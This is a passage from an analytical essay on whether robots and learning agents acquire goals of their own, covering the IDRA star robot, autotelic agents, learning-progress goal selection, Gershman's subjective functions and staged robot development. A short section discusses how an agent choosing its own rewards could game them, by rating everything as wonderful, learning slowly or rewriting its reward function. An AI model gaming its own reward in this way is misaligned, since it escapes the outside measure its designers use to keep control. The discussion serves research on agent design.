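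The wiring made the robot's apparent jump in interest from coloured stars to a black one more likely than it may seem. The designers sent colour to one module and only grey images to the categoriser, where a black star was just a darker version of a red one. Whatever the robot learned to single out therefore had to be something other than colour. The designers did not choose stars in particular, at least not in the program.

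The experiment lacked an obvious control. The coloured board showed only stars, so nobody knows what the robot would have done after seeing coloured circles. It should then have looked at a black circle. If it had still gone to the black star, the star would be the shape that best matches almost anything in the robot's memory, perhaps because of its many edges. Training two robots on different coloured shapes and then showing both the same black board would settle whether the colour training determines the choice.

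Franchi and colleagues repeated their tests several times from different starting positions, but they report no statistics because, they explain, learning always converged at about 1,000 cycles. We therefore know how fast the robot learned, but not how much longer it looked at the star than at the other shapes, or how often it failed to do so. Oddly, in the trial that Burrafato and Florio illustrate, the robot hardly looked at the red star on the coloured board. They put this down to bad luck and expected it to even out with more steps. That is plausible, since the head moved at random, but they did not run the extra steps.

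### The arm and the red toy

The arm experiment tested whether the robot could learn to act. The researchers fixed the NAO's head, put a red toy in its right hand and let it move four joints of that arm. The robot had the same instinct for colour as before, and nobody had programmed a movement to bring the toy into view.

The motor system builds each movement out of five simple bursts of activity, spread evenly over time. Each burst rises and falls along a bell-shaped curve:

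*p* = exp(−(*x* − *c*)²/2σ²)

Here *x* is the time, *c* is the moment when the burst peaks and σ is its width. For each joint, a movement is a weighted sum of the five bursts, so learning a movement means finding good weights. The system keeps a table with a row for each of about 100 kinds of situation and a column for each movement it has tried. Each cell records the relevant signal that followed. If a movement has led to a high signal from the current situation, the robot repeats it. If not, it tries a movement it hasn't tried there, and if they have all failed, it generates a new one at random.

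The robot moved randomly for a few tens of steps before the table became useful. Over 1,000 steps, its hand began returning often to certain positions. In the three groups of positions with the highest signals, the toy was near the centre of the camera's view.

The robot had thus learned to choose movements by their results, which the head in the star experiment never did. But it chose each movement independently of the last, so it could not combine two movements to reach a position that neither could reach alone, as the Atari program could with its key and door. Burrafato and Florio report that the arm alternated between random positions and good ones. From many good positions, it had learned no movement that led to another good one. The robot also stopped exploring once it had found a movement that worked.

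The robot learned to move its arm to bring something red into view, which its instinct had favoured from the start. Franchi and colleagues write that it learned to move according to its instincts. In the star experiment, the robot acquired a new interest but did not choose actions. Neither experiment therefore shows a robot choosing actions to satisfy an interest it had acquired. The researchers could have tested for this by putting a black star in the hand of a robot that had already learned to single out stars, and seeing whether the robot learned to lift it.

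### A new goal or a conditioned preference

A sceptic could argue that the robot in the star experiment acquired a conditioned preference, not a new goal. The robot encountered star shapes together with colour, and afterwards it responded to star shapes as it had responded to colour. Similarly, a dog that hears a bell before every meal begins to salivate at the bell, but nobody concludes that hearing bells has become one of the dog's goals.

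Manzotti has a wider reason to see more in the robot's new interest, because *Towards Artificial Consciousness* (Manzotti, 2007) proposed that consciousness is a kind of process and connected this idea with an agent's capacity to develop new goals. If motives are processes too, the robot may have one simply because one encounter with a star makes further encounters more likely. That condition seems too weak, since a muddy track has no motives but also meets it: every cart that uses the track deepens the ruts and makes the next cart more likely to follow them. In *From the Perspective of Artificial Intelligence*, Manzotti (2014) claimed less for a proposed architecture that would develop its own goals, and said it did not pretend to be conclusive or "experimentally satisfying".

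Even if the star interest is a conditioned preference, it may also be a goal, because some conditioned preferences last. A dog conditioned to salivate at a bell stops if the bell rings often enough without food, but someone who first ate olives to please her in-laws may still buy them after the divorce. Both cases begin with one thing accompanying another, but only the woman comes to want something for its own sake. The four senses of acquiring a goal help place the robot between these cases.

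The arm clearly acquired a *new means*, since it learned movements that brought colour into view. The interest in stars is not a means, because looking at a black star never brought the robot any colour. For the same reason, the interest is a poor example of a *new subgoal*. A subgoal should also lapse, but nothing in IDRA's learning rule would make this interest do so.

That seems to leave a *new final goal*. The interest persisted when the colour was gone, and the goal signal counts for as much as the instinct signal in deciding what the robot does. However, the persistence is an artefact of the learning rule, which cannot lower the network's weights. The robot therefore could not learn that stars no longer came with colour, whereas the woman who took up running to lose weight knew that her original reason had gone. Franchi and colleagues acknowledge that IDRA has no way to forget, although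 they want one mainly to keep the network from becoming too complex.

Arguably, the robot also acquired a *new standard for adopting goals*. Anything that raises the relevant signal above the threshold can enter its memory, and once the robot has learned to single out stars, a black star can raise that signal just as a patch of red can. A robot that kept seeing black stars beside a doorway might therefore store images of the doorway too, and develop an interest in doorways without colour playing any part. This is IDRA's most open-ended feature, but the experiment could not show it because the robot's memory was full by the time the black board returned. One board with three stars had used up all 128 categories, leaving no room for new interests. That is far from the unlimited hierarchy that a teleologically open agent is supposed to have.

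One way to tell a conditioned response from a new final goal would be to leave the robot in front of the black board for many thousands of cycles and see whether its interest fades. We already know it wouldn't fade in IDRA as Franchi and colleagues ran it, because the weights would stay at 1. Burrafato and Florio mention that the control signal *h* could be the relevant signal instead of a fixed 1, but the interest still wouldn't fade. In front of a black star the instinct signal is 0, so the relevant signal is *yw*, the product for the best-matching category. The change in that category's weight is then η(*yw* × *y* − *wy*²), which is 0.

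The interest would fade if *h* were the instinct signal and the program no longer locked high weights at 1. In front of a black star, *h* would be 0, and a category with an activation of 0.8 would lose 6.4 per cent of its weight at each update, or about half in 11 updates. A robot with the same camera, instinct and early experience would then behave like the dog with the bell. One term in the designers' equation therefore determines whether the interest lasts, whatever the robot experiences.

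A fairer test needs a robot for which both outcomes are possible. It would have to learn how much colour to expect from a sight separately from how much to favour that sight, so that its preference could either follow its expectation or diverge from it, depending on its experience. The experimenter would let the robot learn about coloured stars, then show it black ones until it stopped expecting colour from them, and then give it an arm movement that brings a star into view. If the robot stops making the movement, stars mattered to it only as a sign of colour. If it keeps bringing the star into view, and switches to a different movement when the old one stops working, it has a new final goal. A second robot, trained on coloured circles, should do the same for circles and not for stars.

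## Agents that set their own goals

The star robot started with a preference for colour. Other researchers' machines start with a preference for whatever they are currently getting better at, and use it to decide what to attempt next. This preference isn't tied to any particular feature of the world.

### Intrinsic motivation

A child who spends half an hour stacking blocks usually gets no reward for it. Psychologists attribute such behaviour to *intrinsic motivation*, a drive to learn, find novelty or gain competence even when no outside task requires it. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) describes one view of why animals have this drive. In this view, extrinsic motivations such as hunger monitor the state of the body and bring immediate benefits, while intrinsic motivations monitor how much the brain is learning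 and bring benefits later.

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, distinguishes two ways of building intrinsic motivation into a machine. Engineers can reward the machine for what it experiences, for example when it sees something it had not predicted. Such a machine needs no goals, since it can simply go wherever the surprises are. They can also reward it for achieving goals it has set itself. An agent that represents, generates and pursues its own goals, and scores its own success, is called *autotelic*, from the Greek words for "self" and "end".

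### One round of learning

In the survey, a goal consists of a description of an outcome and a test that measures how close the agent has come to it. Suppose a robot arm is learning to push a cube around a table. The description might be a pair of coordinates, and the test might return 1 if the cube is within five centimetres of them and 0 otherwise.

The arm could learn a separate set of movements for every spot on the table, but then it might learn nothing about one spot from practising another. Many autotelic agents instead learn a single *goal-conditioned policy*, which takes the goal as one of its inputs:

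action = π(*s*, *g*)

Here π is the policy, *s* is the current situation and *g* is the description of the goal. With the cube in the same place, the arm pushes it left for one value of *g* and right for another. The Atari program chose its actions from the situation alone because its goal never changed.

A fully autotelic agent repeats six steps:

1. It represents a space of possible goals, such as every spot on the table.
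2. It picks one of them, say a spot near the left edge.
3. It acts, using the policy to choose each movement.
4. It applies its own test to see whether the cube has arrived. Nobody else has to score the attempt.
5. It adjusts the policy to make success more likely, and updates its estimate of how much progress it is making on goals of this sort.
6. It extends the space. If the cube has fallen off the table, for instance, the agent might add spots on the floor.

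The agent can learn from failed attempts too. If the cube ends up near the right edge, the agent can treat that spot as though it had been the goal, and learn how to get the cube there. Researchers call this *hindsight learning*. The agent also keeps the same goal from the second step to the fourth, which is a simple form of the commitment that Bratman thought essential to intentions.

Few agents do all six steps for themselves. Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic if it does the second step itself, even when engineers supply the space of goals and the tests. One of their examples is Agent57, a program that chooses at the start of each training episode how to weight rewards from its task against rewards for exploring. Its makers did not describe this as setting a goal, but Colas and colleagues point out that Agent57 becomes autotelic if we count the choosing mechanism as part of the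 agent. The program does the same thing wherever we draw that boundary, so "sets its own goals" must mean more than that a choice takes place inside the machine if it is to mean anything important.

### Choosing what to practise

If the arm chose its goals at random, it would waste time on spots it could already hit and on others it could never reach. Choosing goals at which it succeeds about half of the time would avoid both extremes, but could still leave it with goals that practice can't improve, such as making a coin land heads. A robot that rewards itself for surprise has a similar weakness, and could keep watching television static because it never becomes predictable.

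*Learning progress* is meant to avoid both traps by measuring change. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, compared an agent's success rate over its latest attempts at a kind of goal with its rate over the same number of attempts before that:

learning progress = *C*(latest *l* attempts) − *C*(previous *l* attempts)

Here *C* is the share of attempts that succeeded. The agent makes a fraction ε of its choices at random and the rest in proportion to progress. If there are *N* kinds of goal, and *LP*ᵢ is the progress on kind *i*, the chance of choosing that kind is

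*p*ᵢ = ε/*N* + (1 − ε) × |*LP*ᵢ| / (the sum of |*LP*| over all kinds)

The vertical bars mean that a fall in the success rate counts as much as a rise, so the agent goes back to a skill it is losing.

Suppose the arm can practise three things and makes a fifth of its choices at random:

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Progress | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cube to a spot | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 84% |
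| Reach a point | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 9% |
| Stack one cube on another | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7% |

For pushing, the calculation is 0.2/3 + 0.8 × 0.30/0.31, or about 0.84. The arm has almost mastered reaching and can't yet stack at all, so it mostly practises pushing.

Suppose that later pushing has gone from 0.90 to 0.92, reaching has stayed at 0.96, and stacking has gone from 0 to 0.08. The chance of choosing stacking jumps to 71 per cent. The arm has moved on to a harder skill without anyone telling it when. Without the random choices, it would have stopped practising stacking as soon as it recorded no progress, and might never have learned it.

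Luck can still mislead the agent if it keeps short records. If it compares 10 coin tosses with the next 10, the share of heads will differ by about 0.18 on average, which can look like rapid progress. With 1,000 tosses in each period, the difference falls to about 0.02. But longer records also make the agent slower to notice real changes. In *CURIOUS*, Colas and colleagues acknowledge that their averages sometimes kept the agent practising a skill it had already mastered, or made it slow to attend to one it had become able to learn.

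### Where the possible goals come from

An agent can choose only goals that it can describe, and in most projects engineers define the space of possible descriptions by hand. That space can still be enormous. In one DeepMind project, goals were combinations of conditions such as being near, seeing or holding an object, but engineers had to list the conditions first. Similarly, nobody may have thought of the exact spot that the arm chooses on the table, but the designers made that choice possible when they supplied the coordinates.

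An agent can also learn its descriptions from camera images. A neural network compresses each image into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the image from them. A new list then describes a scene the agent could try to bring about, and the agent can score itself by how far the numbers for its present view are from those for the goal. Engineers don't have to define a cube or a position. However, the network might give a shadow as much weight as the cube, and the agent could improve its score by waiting for the shadow to move with the sun. Some researchers therefore steer such agents towards features the agents can control.

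Other agents take their goals from effects they happen to produce. If the arm accidentally knocks the cube into a box, it can try to do it again on purpose. Sigaud and colleagues trace this idea to work from 2004 in which an agent formed a new goal whenever it encountered a "salient event". Such goals are more plausibly acquired than goals picked from a ready-made space, because their content comes from the agent's own history. The designers still decided what would count as salient.

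Agents that draw their goals from past images or effects have trouble setting goals beyond what they have encountered. Children can imagine outcomes they have never seen, partly because language lets them combine familiar words in new ways. A large language model can produce many such combinations from the start.

### A robot arm and a small zoo

The *CURIOUS* experiments used a simulated arm and two cubes. The arm could reach for a point, push a cube, pick it up and place it, or stack it on the other cube. It learned these skills in stages, roughly in that order, without a preset schedule.

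Colas and colleagues then added goals that the arm could not achieve, such as pushing cubes that were out of reach and moved at random. With seven impossible goals and four achievable ones, an agent that chooses evenly among them spends only 36 per cent of its attempts on goals it can learn. The advantage of choosing goals by learning progress grew as the researchers added more impossible ones.

In another test, the researchers shifted the arm's perception of one cube after about 237,500 attempts, so that the arm began to miss it. Agents that chose goals by learning progress regained 95 per cent of their earlier performance after 43,000 more attempts, while agents that chose at random needed 78,000. This is good evidence that using learning progress helps an agent recover a lost skill. However, learning progress also determined which past experiences the agents trained on, so better choices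 of goal may not explain the whole difference.

The arm gained *new means*, one of the four senses of acquiring a goal. It learned movements that nobody had programmed, but it did not acquire the goal of stacking, because the designers had written that goal and the test for it into the program before training. Colas and colleagues say they defined the goals by hand as a temporary aid, and that a more autonomous agent should construct its own.

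The method also becomes impractical when there are too many goals to keep a record for each. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in a text-based world called Little-Zoo, where an agent can pick up objects, grow plants with water, and use what it has grown to raise animals. They gave the agent 25,000 goals. Four fifths were impossible because something was missing, such as water for the plants, and only about 25 involved raising a carnivore. An agent that spread 500,000 attempts evenly would try each goal about 20 times, which is too few to measure progress reliably.

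Their agent was a small language model with 248 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network. A second copy of the model learned to predict from the wording of a goal whether the agent would succeed. The program also kept older versions of this predictor, and measured progress on a goal by comparing predictions:

progress on *g* = |*C*(*g*) now − *C*(*g*) earlier|

Because the predictor makes similar predictions for similar goals, successfully raising one animal could increase the predicted success for another that the agent had never tried to raise. The agent chose all its goals at random at first, and the share chosen at random gradually fell to a fifth.

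Over eight runs, MAGELLAN was the only method to reach at least 90 per cent success in every category without help from experts. A method that used goals grouped by experts learned faster, because the researchers had put all the impossible goals into one group that it could easily ignore. On goals not seen in training, MAGELLAN's predictions differed from actual success rates by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately and 0.09 for the one with expert groups. MAGELLAN's predictions were worst on goals involving carnivores, with an error of 0.30.

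Unlike the arm, the zoo agent learned to judge its own abilities, even for unfamiliar goals. This changed its estimates of which goals would lead to progress, but progress remained its standard for adopting them. The goals also came from the environment, so the agent gained new ways to achieve goals and a better way to choose among those the researchers had supplied.

### Goals written by a language model

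With a language model, researchers no longer have to supply a list of goals. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let a small model, Qwen3-4B, read and write files, encouraged it to be curious, and had it generate its own tasks. These could have been almost anything that can be done with text and code, but the tasks it generated were to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit converter and several programs for checking square numbers.

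Nachkov and colleagues think the agent chose these tasks because they are common exercises in the text that such models learn from. The agent explored its files only when the prompt encouraged it to. It also repeated tasks it had failed to record, but chose more varied ones when the researchers encouraged it to store each task with its actions and outcome. An unlimited range of possible goals is therefore of little use to an agent that keeps choosing similar ones. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that language models also choose goals differently from people.

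In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) obtained much more varied behaviour from a stronger model. They had Claude Opus 4.7 control a body on a simulated island with high platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The program began each session with the word "Begin" and prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped, but gave it no task or reward. Every hour the program restored the island and cleared the conversation, so the agent kept only what it had written in its files. Thirteen agents each spent 30 hours there.

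One agent put eight cubes around a monument it had built and announced that it would hop all the way round without touching the ground. Another drew with the cubes in each of 25 consecutive hours. At the start of each hour, it checked a list of its earlier figures and chose one that wasn't on it. In most autotelic agents, engineers write the test of success, but a third agent wrote its own. It claimed a record of 50 juggling cycles, then noticed that it had recaptured the cube each time before the cube could fly, so it cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

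To test whether the agents had learned anything useful, Cloos and colleagues gave them tasks that nobody had mentioned before and compared them with new agents. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, against 3.5 for the new agents. Six of the experienced agents had discovered that a cube goes much higher if the agent throws it while jumping, which the designers did not know their simulator allowed. When the researchers erased every mention of this from one agent's files, the time it needed to throw a cube onto the highest point rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. But one agent had wrongly noted that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them, and it built taller towers once the researchers deleted the note.

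The experiments on the notes show that the agents acquired new means, but it is harder to tell whether they acquired goals of their own. Each agent had a file stating that it was naturally curious, got bored easily and loved exploring, and a system prompt telling it to do whatever it wanted. The description of it as easily bored already gives an agent a reason not to draw the same figure twice. The researchers ran five more agents without this file and with a shorter prompt. Removing the text can show how much the agents' behaviour depended on it, but the model has also learned from a great deal of human writing what a curious character would do on an island.

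The same editing method could help separate an agent's ambitions from its skills. The researchers could erase every note about wanting to hop round the monument but keep the notes on how to jump. If the agent took up the same challenge again, its ambition would probably come from the model or the prompt. If only agents that still had those notes pursued it, the ambition would depend on their history. It might still be a *new subgoal*, pursued to stay interested, but its content would have come from what happened on the island.

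### An objective that comes from the agent

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, asks whether an agent could derive its objective from itself. In machine learning, an objective function is the measure of performance that learning improves. It is usually defined the same way for every agent, such as one point for each red object in a basket. Gershman proposes a *subjective function*, a measure that depends on the agent's state, so two agents with the same subjective function can find different goals worth pursuing.

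Gershman's agent works on two levels. The upper level chooses a goal, and the lower level learns to reach it, receiving a reward of 1 when it does. Gershman has the upper level choose goals that will turn out better than the agent expects, because if it only maximised reward, it would keep choosing the nearest goal it could achieve.

The measure is the total of the agent's future prediction errors, with later ones counting for less. Each error δ has the same form as in temporal-difference learning, the method by which the tea robot learned to dislike rattling. For a goal *g* and a starting situation *s*,

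*U*(*s*, *g*) = expected total of δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = *V*(*s*, *g*) − *V̂*(*s*, *g*)

*V* is how well the agent will actually do, with delayed rewards counting for less, and *V̂* is the agent's estimate of *V*. The sum reduces to a single difference because each error adds the estimate for the next situation, which the following error subtracts. The estimates cancel only if they stay fixed or change slowly while we add up the errors.

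Suppose a goal is two steps away and γ is 0.9, so reaching it is worth 0.9², or 0.81. If the agent estimates that value at 0.30, *U* is 0.51 and the goal is attractive. Once the agent has learned the correct value, *U* is 0 and the agent looks for another goal. *U* is also 0 for a goal that the agent cannot reach and does not expect to reach.

Gershman's rule is similar to choosing goals by learning progress, but the two differ when a skill gets worse. The arm in *CURIOUS* practised a skill more when its success rate fell, because a fall counted as much as a rise. Under Gershman's rule, an agent that is losing a skill still has a high estimate of what it can do, so its attempts fall short of that estimate and it tends to avoid the goal. The goal can become attractive again only after the estimate has come down.

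An agent that can choose its own rewards might also cheat by treating every situation as wonderful. Gershman's rule makes this pointless, since an agent that expects everything to be wonderful has no pleasant surprises left. It could still try to keep its expectations low by learning slowly. To discourage that, Gershman mixes *U* with ordinary value:

α*V* + (1 − α)*U*

The number α is between 0 and 1. If it is above 0, an agent loses some value by deliberately learning slowly.

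A practical difficulty is that the agent has only an estimate of *V*. If it could tell exactly how far the estimate fell short, it could correct it at once, and no goal would attract it any longer. It would have to predict from experience which goals are likely to turn out better than it estimates. Gershman recognises that the upper level must make such predictions, and says that the framework is "not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm". He reports no experiment in which an agent used it.

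He relies instead on research about people. In one experiment he describes, four- and five-year-olds entered a room with pencils attached to the wall, some within easy reach and others so high that the children had to jump. When an adult asked them to get a pencil, most took an easy one, but when the adult suggested making a game of it, they tended to jump for a high one. Gershman suggests that jumping teaches children more about what they can do. The result fits his proposal and a preference for learning progress equally well, so his theory needs support from cases where the two predict different behavior, such as when someone is losing a skill.

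### Changing goals under a fixed rule

Gershman's agent would derive its goals from its own expectations, but he supplied the formula, and somebody would have to set α. The same objection applies to autotelic agents in general, because their designers fixed the rule that picks their changing goals. Nachkov and colleagues raise it about their own agent, saying its goals are always constrained by "its implementation or system prompt". Cloos and colleagues make a similar point about earlier systems, in which an engineered measure of novelty or progress still determines what counts as development. A sceptic could conclude that the arm has only one goal, to make progress, and that pushing and stacking are ways of achieving it.

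The sceptic has some mathematical support. Gershman acknowledges that one can always rewrite his two-level agent as an ordinary agent with a single, fixed reward function, by treating its internal state as part of the situation. But fixed rules need not mean fixed goals, as with Turing's learning machine. We could also describe a person by fixed rules if we knew enough about how her brain changes with experience.

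A better test is to remove the reason for choosing a goal and see what the agent does. Once the arm in *CURIOUS* had mastered reaching and stopped improving, it seldom chose to reach, as we would expect if reaching were a subgoal. During an attempt, though, the reward depends on whether the arm achieves the goal it has chosen, so it will push a cube to the chosen spot even if it learns nothing from doing so. Similarly, someone may take up crosswords because she likes getting better at them, but while she is solving one she is trying to find the words. The arm pursues its goal for its own sake only until it next has to choose, so it has not acquired a lasting *new final goal*.

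Defenders of autotelic agents can point out that people did not design their own curiosity either. Weng's definition of mental development, which Sigaud and colleagues quote, allows the program that guides it to be "coded in the genes or artificially designed". This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a machine with a fixed rule can't have goals of its own, but it doesn't show that any particular machine has them.

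They can also argue that a rule about progress doesn't determine what the goals are. The star robot's instinct directed it to colour, whereas a preference for progress could lead one machine to juggling and another to drawing. On the island, one agent repeatedly climbed the highest platforms, while another never went onto a platform and spent most of its time making pictures. But variety alone proves little, because a program that picks random coordinates will also produce goals that nobody specified individually.

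A new goal is also not necessarily one the agent acquired, because novelty depends on the observer. Sigaud and colleagues define an open-ended process as one that continues indefinitely to produce things that an observer considers novel from time to time. On this definition, the same goal can be new to a visitor and familiar to the engineer who wrote the list. To show that an agent acquired a goal, we need to trace the goal's content to the agent's history. An agent that tries to repeat an accidental effect meets this condition better than the arm or the zoo agent, whose goals were available before they began. But if it pursues the effect only while it is learning, it has gained just a *new subgoal*.

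The rule for choosing goals could perhaps change as well. Some machine-learning systems already adjust their own reward functions. Gershman notes that these adjustments usually depend on an outside measure of performance, because otherwise a system could get the highest score just by changing its reward function. The designers then keep control through that measure.

A more convincing case would be an agent whose experience changed which goals it was willing to pursue. Suppose the arm breaks a glass near the edge of the table, and afterwards consistently turns down goals near the edge even when they offer the most progress. If no penalty for breakages explains this, and the arm has not just misjudged how much it would learn there, it has a new standard for adopting goals. None of these experiments produced such a case. The agent that cancelled its juggling record came closest, since it gave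 up a success it could have kept. It changed how it scored that one goal, but the way it decided which goals to adopt stayed the same.

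## What stages and teachers add

The simulated arm in *CURIOUS* learned to reach before it learned to stack, although nobody had set that order in advance. Children also learn in a fairly regular order, and usually sit before they crawl and crawl before they walk. The psychologist Jean Piaget described childhood as a series of developmental stages. In each stage, he argued, a child can learn some things but not yet others, and what happens in that stage prepares the child for the next. Unlike the arm, children also have people who show them what to do, name things for them and tell them what they have just done.

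Stages and teachers might only help a robot learn faster. They are relevant to whether the robot's goals are its own if they also affect which goals it ends up with, or whether it has any goals at all.

### Timetables, thresholds and emergent stages

Suppose engineers want a humanoid robot to learn to control its eyes before it moves its head. They could lock the neck and unlock it after twenty minutes, regardless of what the robot has learned. They could unlock it once the robot's gaze lands on nine targets out of ten. Or they could leave the neck free and find that the robot still learns to use its head second, because a robot that can't control its eyes learns little from moving its head.

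| Kind of stage | When the next stage begins | What the designers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Timetabled | At a set time | What to hold back, in what order and for how long |
| Threshold | When the robot reaches a set level of competence | What to hold back, in what order, and the level required |
| Emergent | When earlier learning makes something new learnable or interesting | The learning rule, the body and the surroundings |

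Real projects often mix these. In *A psychology based approach for longitudinal development in cognitive robotics*, Law, Shaw and colleagues (2014) distinguish constraints that imitate the maturing of the body, such as weak neck muscles, from constraints that come from the robot's experience and surroundings. They classify some constraints in their own experiment as both. In *Emergence of stages for the development of body schemas*, Shaw and Lee (2016) report that stages appear as a robot fills its maps with experience, but they also adjusted the schedule for lifting constraints to match infant development.

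### An arm that learned to touch

In *Developmental Learning for Autonomous Robots*, Lee, Meng and Chao (2007) used threshold stages to teach a robot arm about the space around it. The arm had two joints and moved a few centimetres above a table. A fingertip sensor could detect objects underneath.

The robot had no task. Its program assigned high excitation to any sensation the robot had not had recently, and lowered that excitation as the sensation became familiar. The robot tended to repeat whatever had accompanied the most exciting sensation. To get it started, the researchers gave it one reflex, a sweep of the hand from rest at its side to the middle of its body, roughly where a mouth would be.

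The robot recorded what it learned in two linked maps, one for the arm's sensed position and one for the motor signals that had moved the arm there. Each map consisted of overlapping circular patches, called fields, which the robot filled in as its arm reached new positions.

The researchers first switched off the fingertip sensor. The hand moved back and forth between its resting place and the body until this movement lost its novelty. The program then added spontaneous movements, and the arm began to explore the edges of its range, pushing aside any objects tall enough to block it. Once the arm had almost stopped finding new fields, the program switched on the sensor. The hand then stopped when it met an object and went back to touch it repeatedly. When there were several objects, the arm touched each in turn, returning to the first after the others had lost their novelty.

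The researchers plotted how the maps grew over 500 trials. By trial 100 the arm had found 54 fields at the edge of its range, about 85 per cent of those possible. It found none in the interior until the researchers put two objects on the table at trial 106. They moved these objects at trial 180 and added two more at trial 400, and both changes led the arm to find more interior fields.

Lee and colleagues also varied how finely the maps divided up space, using fields 40, 20 or 10 units across. Large fields let the robot cover its space quickly but reach a given place only approximately. Halving the diameter means about four times as many fields are needed to cover the same area. The best approach they found was to start with the coarsest map and switch to a finer one once the robot had visited every field in the current map. In the run they show, the switches came at trials 34 and 68.

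A companion article, *Staged Competence Learning in Developmental Robotics* (2007), calls the general method Lift-Constraint, Act, Saturate. The robot acts under one set of restrictions until it stops learning anything new, and then the program removes a restriction. The robot's experience determines when this happens, but the designers decide the order of removal in advance.

The arm kept touching objects because of a built-in preference for novelty, and it moved on when the novelty wore off. The touching looks like the pursuit of a new goal because nobody programmed the arm to seek out objects, and it did not do so at the start. The new stage gave the existing preference something else to apply to, and the designers controlled the switch to that stage.

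### Four hours with the iCub

Law and colleagues used the same approach on a much larger scale with the iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. They wanted it to follow roughly the first five months of an infant's development, from random movements to reaching for objects and moving them around.

The researchers released the robot's joints in sequence. The eyes could move from the start, the neck only once the robot controlled its eyes well enough, and the arms and waist only once it controlled its gaze. The robot learned to use its arms and waist separately, because otherwise it could not have distinguished the effects of their movements. Events in its surroundings determined which it learned first.

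In the run they report, the robot began to move its head towards targets after 20 minutes and to reach for them after an hour. It was playing with objects after 170 minutes and stacking them after 210. The experiment took less than four hours, including learning in a simulator. The researchers taught the arms their early movements in the simulator because a flailing arm could damage the robot, and transferred the results once the simulated arm could reach accurately.

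The robot remembered its actions as *schemas*, each recording the situation before an action, the action, and the situation afterwards. In one session the researchers showed it a green object. It reached out and touched the object after 18 seconds, and repeated this several times. After 50 seconds, it had generalised the schema from touching a green object in one place to touching an object of any colour anywhere. Just before two minutes it closed its hand on the object. At 2 minutes 19 seconds it moved its hand while still holding the object, and so learned that it could carry things.

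The researchers had programmed a reflex grasp and an action for pressing buttons, but not carrying. The robot also tried pressing while it held the object. Nothing changed when it did this in this session, so the robot made no record of it, but Law and colleagues think such combinations could be a first step towards using tools.

They argue that designers usually specify the goals in systems of this kind, and that a robot should discover goals or give them significance on its own. A schema for carrying represents an outcome, the object in its new position, which is something a goal needs. But the iCub chose whichever schema had the highest excitation, not the one whose outcome it wanted. Excitation depended on how novel the situation was, how closely it resembled past ones and how often the robot had used the schema. The robot therefore learned how to put a thing somewhere without acquiring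 the goal of having it there. A planner could use the same schemas to pursue goals by choosing them for their outcomes.

### What staging improved

Law and colleagues tested whether the order of learning mattered. In one comparison, they gave the iCub robot one-hour sessions to learn to control its eyes and head, and released its neck ten minutes later in each successive session. The robot learned most about its head when they released the neck 10 to 20 minutes after the eyes. Releasing it later left too little time to learn head control.

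When the neck was free from the start, the robot still failed to learn correct head movements until it had partly learned to control its eyes. A reflex turns the eyes to compensate whenever the head moves, so the robot needs to account for its eye movements to work out how its head has moved. It would therefore have learned eye control before head control even without a lock on the neck. Locking the neck saved time by preventing head movements until the robot could learn from them.

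Locking a robot's joints can also limit what it learns. When the researchers locked the robot's head and placed a single object directly in front of it, the robot learned eye movements covering only about half of its visual field, because it could not look far to the side without losing sight of the object. Coverage rose to around 80 per cent after they freed the head, because turning it made the object appear in new places. *A comparison of learning strategies for biologically constrained development of gaze control* (2014) also compares two ways of learning eye and head control, one after the other or both together, and reports that a developmental approach can make learning on the iCub robot fast and cumulative.

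Another comparison concerned reaching. Some of the training began with ten minutes in a simulated womb, where the robot moved its arms at random and remembered the positions in which it touched the wall. Later, it returned to these positions, looked at its hand and practised small movements in several directions. The researchers then measured how far the hand travelled when reaching for 24 targets, compared with a straight line:

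| Training | Length of path compared with a straight line |
|---|---|
| Womb stage, then practice while watching the hand | 107.5% |
| Practice while watching the hand, no womb stage | 149.5% |
| Neither | 179.5% |

The maps may explain the advantage of the womb stage. After ten minutes of watching its hand, a robot with that stage had recorded about 300 small movements spread over 36 arm positions. A robot without it had recorded about 350, but over only 22 positions, most of them in the middle of its range. All three methods had the same amount of time for learning to reach, but if that doesn't include the ten minutes in the womb, some of the advantage may come from extra practice.

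Staging also reduced the number of schemas a simulated robot needed to learn to touch objects within reach and point to those beyond it. With generalisation but no stages, the robot accumulated 19,244 schemas. With both, it needed 227. With stages but no generalisation, it needed 347, so stages reduced the number far more than generalisation did.

These comparisons show that staging can improve speed, accuracy and efficiency, but none of them measured goals. Staging might affect goals indirectly, since a robot that has learned 36 arm positions has more places to aim for than one that has learned 22. To test this, the researchers would have had to let robots with different training choose what to do and compare their choices.

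### The Playground Experiment

The robot's own interests set the order of its learning in *The Playground Experiment*. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, asked whether a machine could find exploration rewarding in itself, as children seem to. They tested their answer on an AIBO, a Sony robot dog that could turn its head, bite and hit. They placed it on a baby's play mat with some toys it could bite or knock about and others it could only look at.

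Their program, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, also follows learning progress, but measures it by prediction instead of success. It predicts what the robot will sense after each action, groups similar situations, and favours actions in the group where its prediction errors are falling fastest. For example, the robot will bite a toy if the error for that action has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4, while the error for biting at empty air has stayed at 0.1 and the error for watching people walk past has stayed at 0.9.

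In *The Playground Experiment*, the robot's first movements had little order. It then spent time on what was easy to predict and gradually turned to harder things, such as biting the toy it could bite and hitting the toy that would swing. Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues emphasise that this sequence appeared "without being manually constructed".

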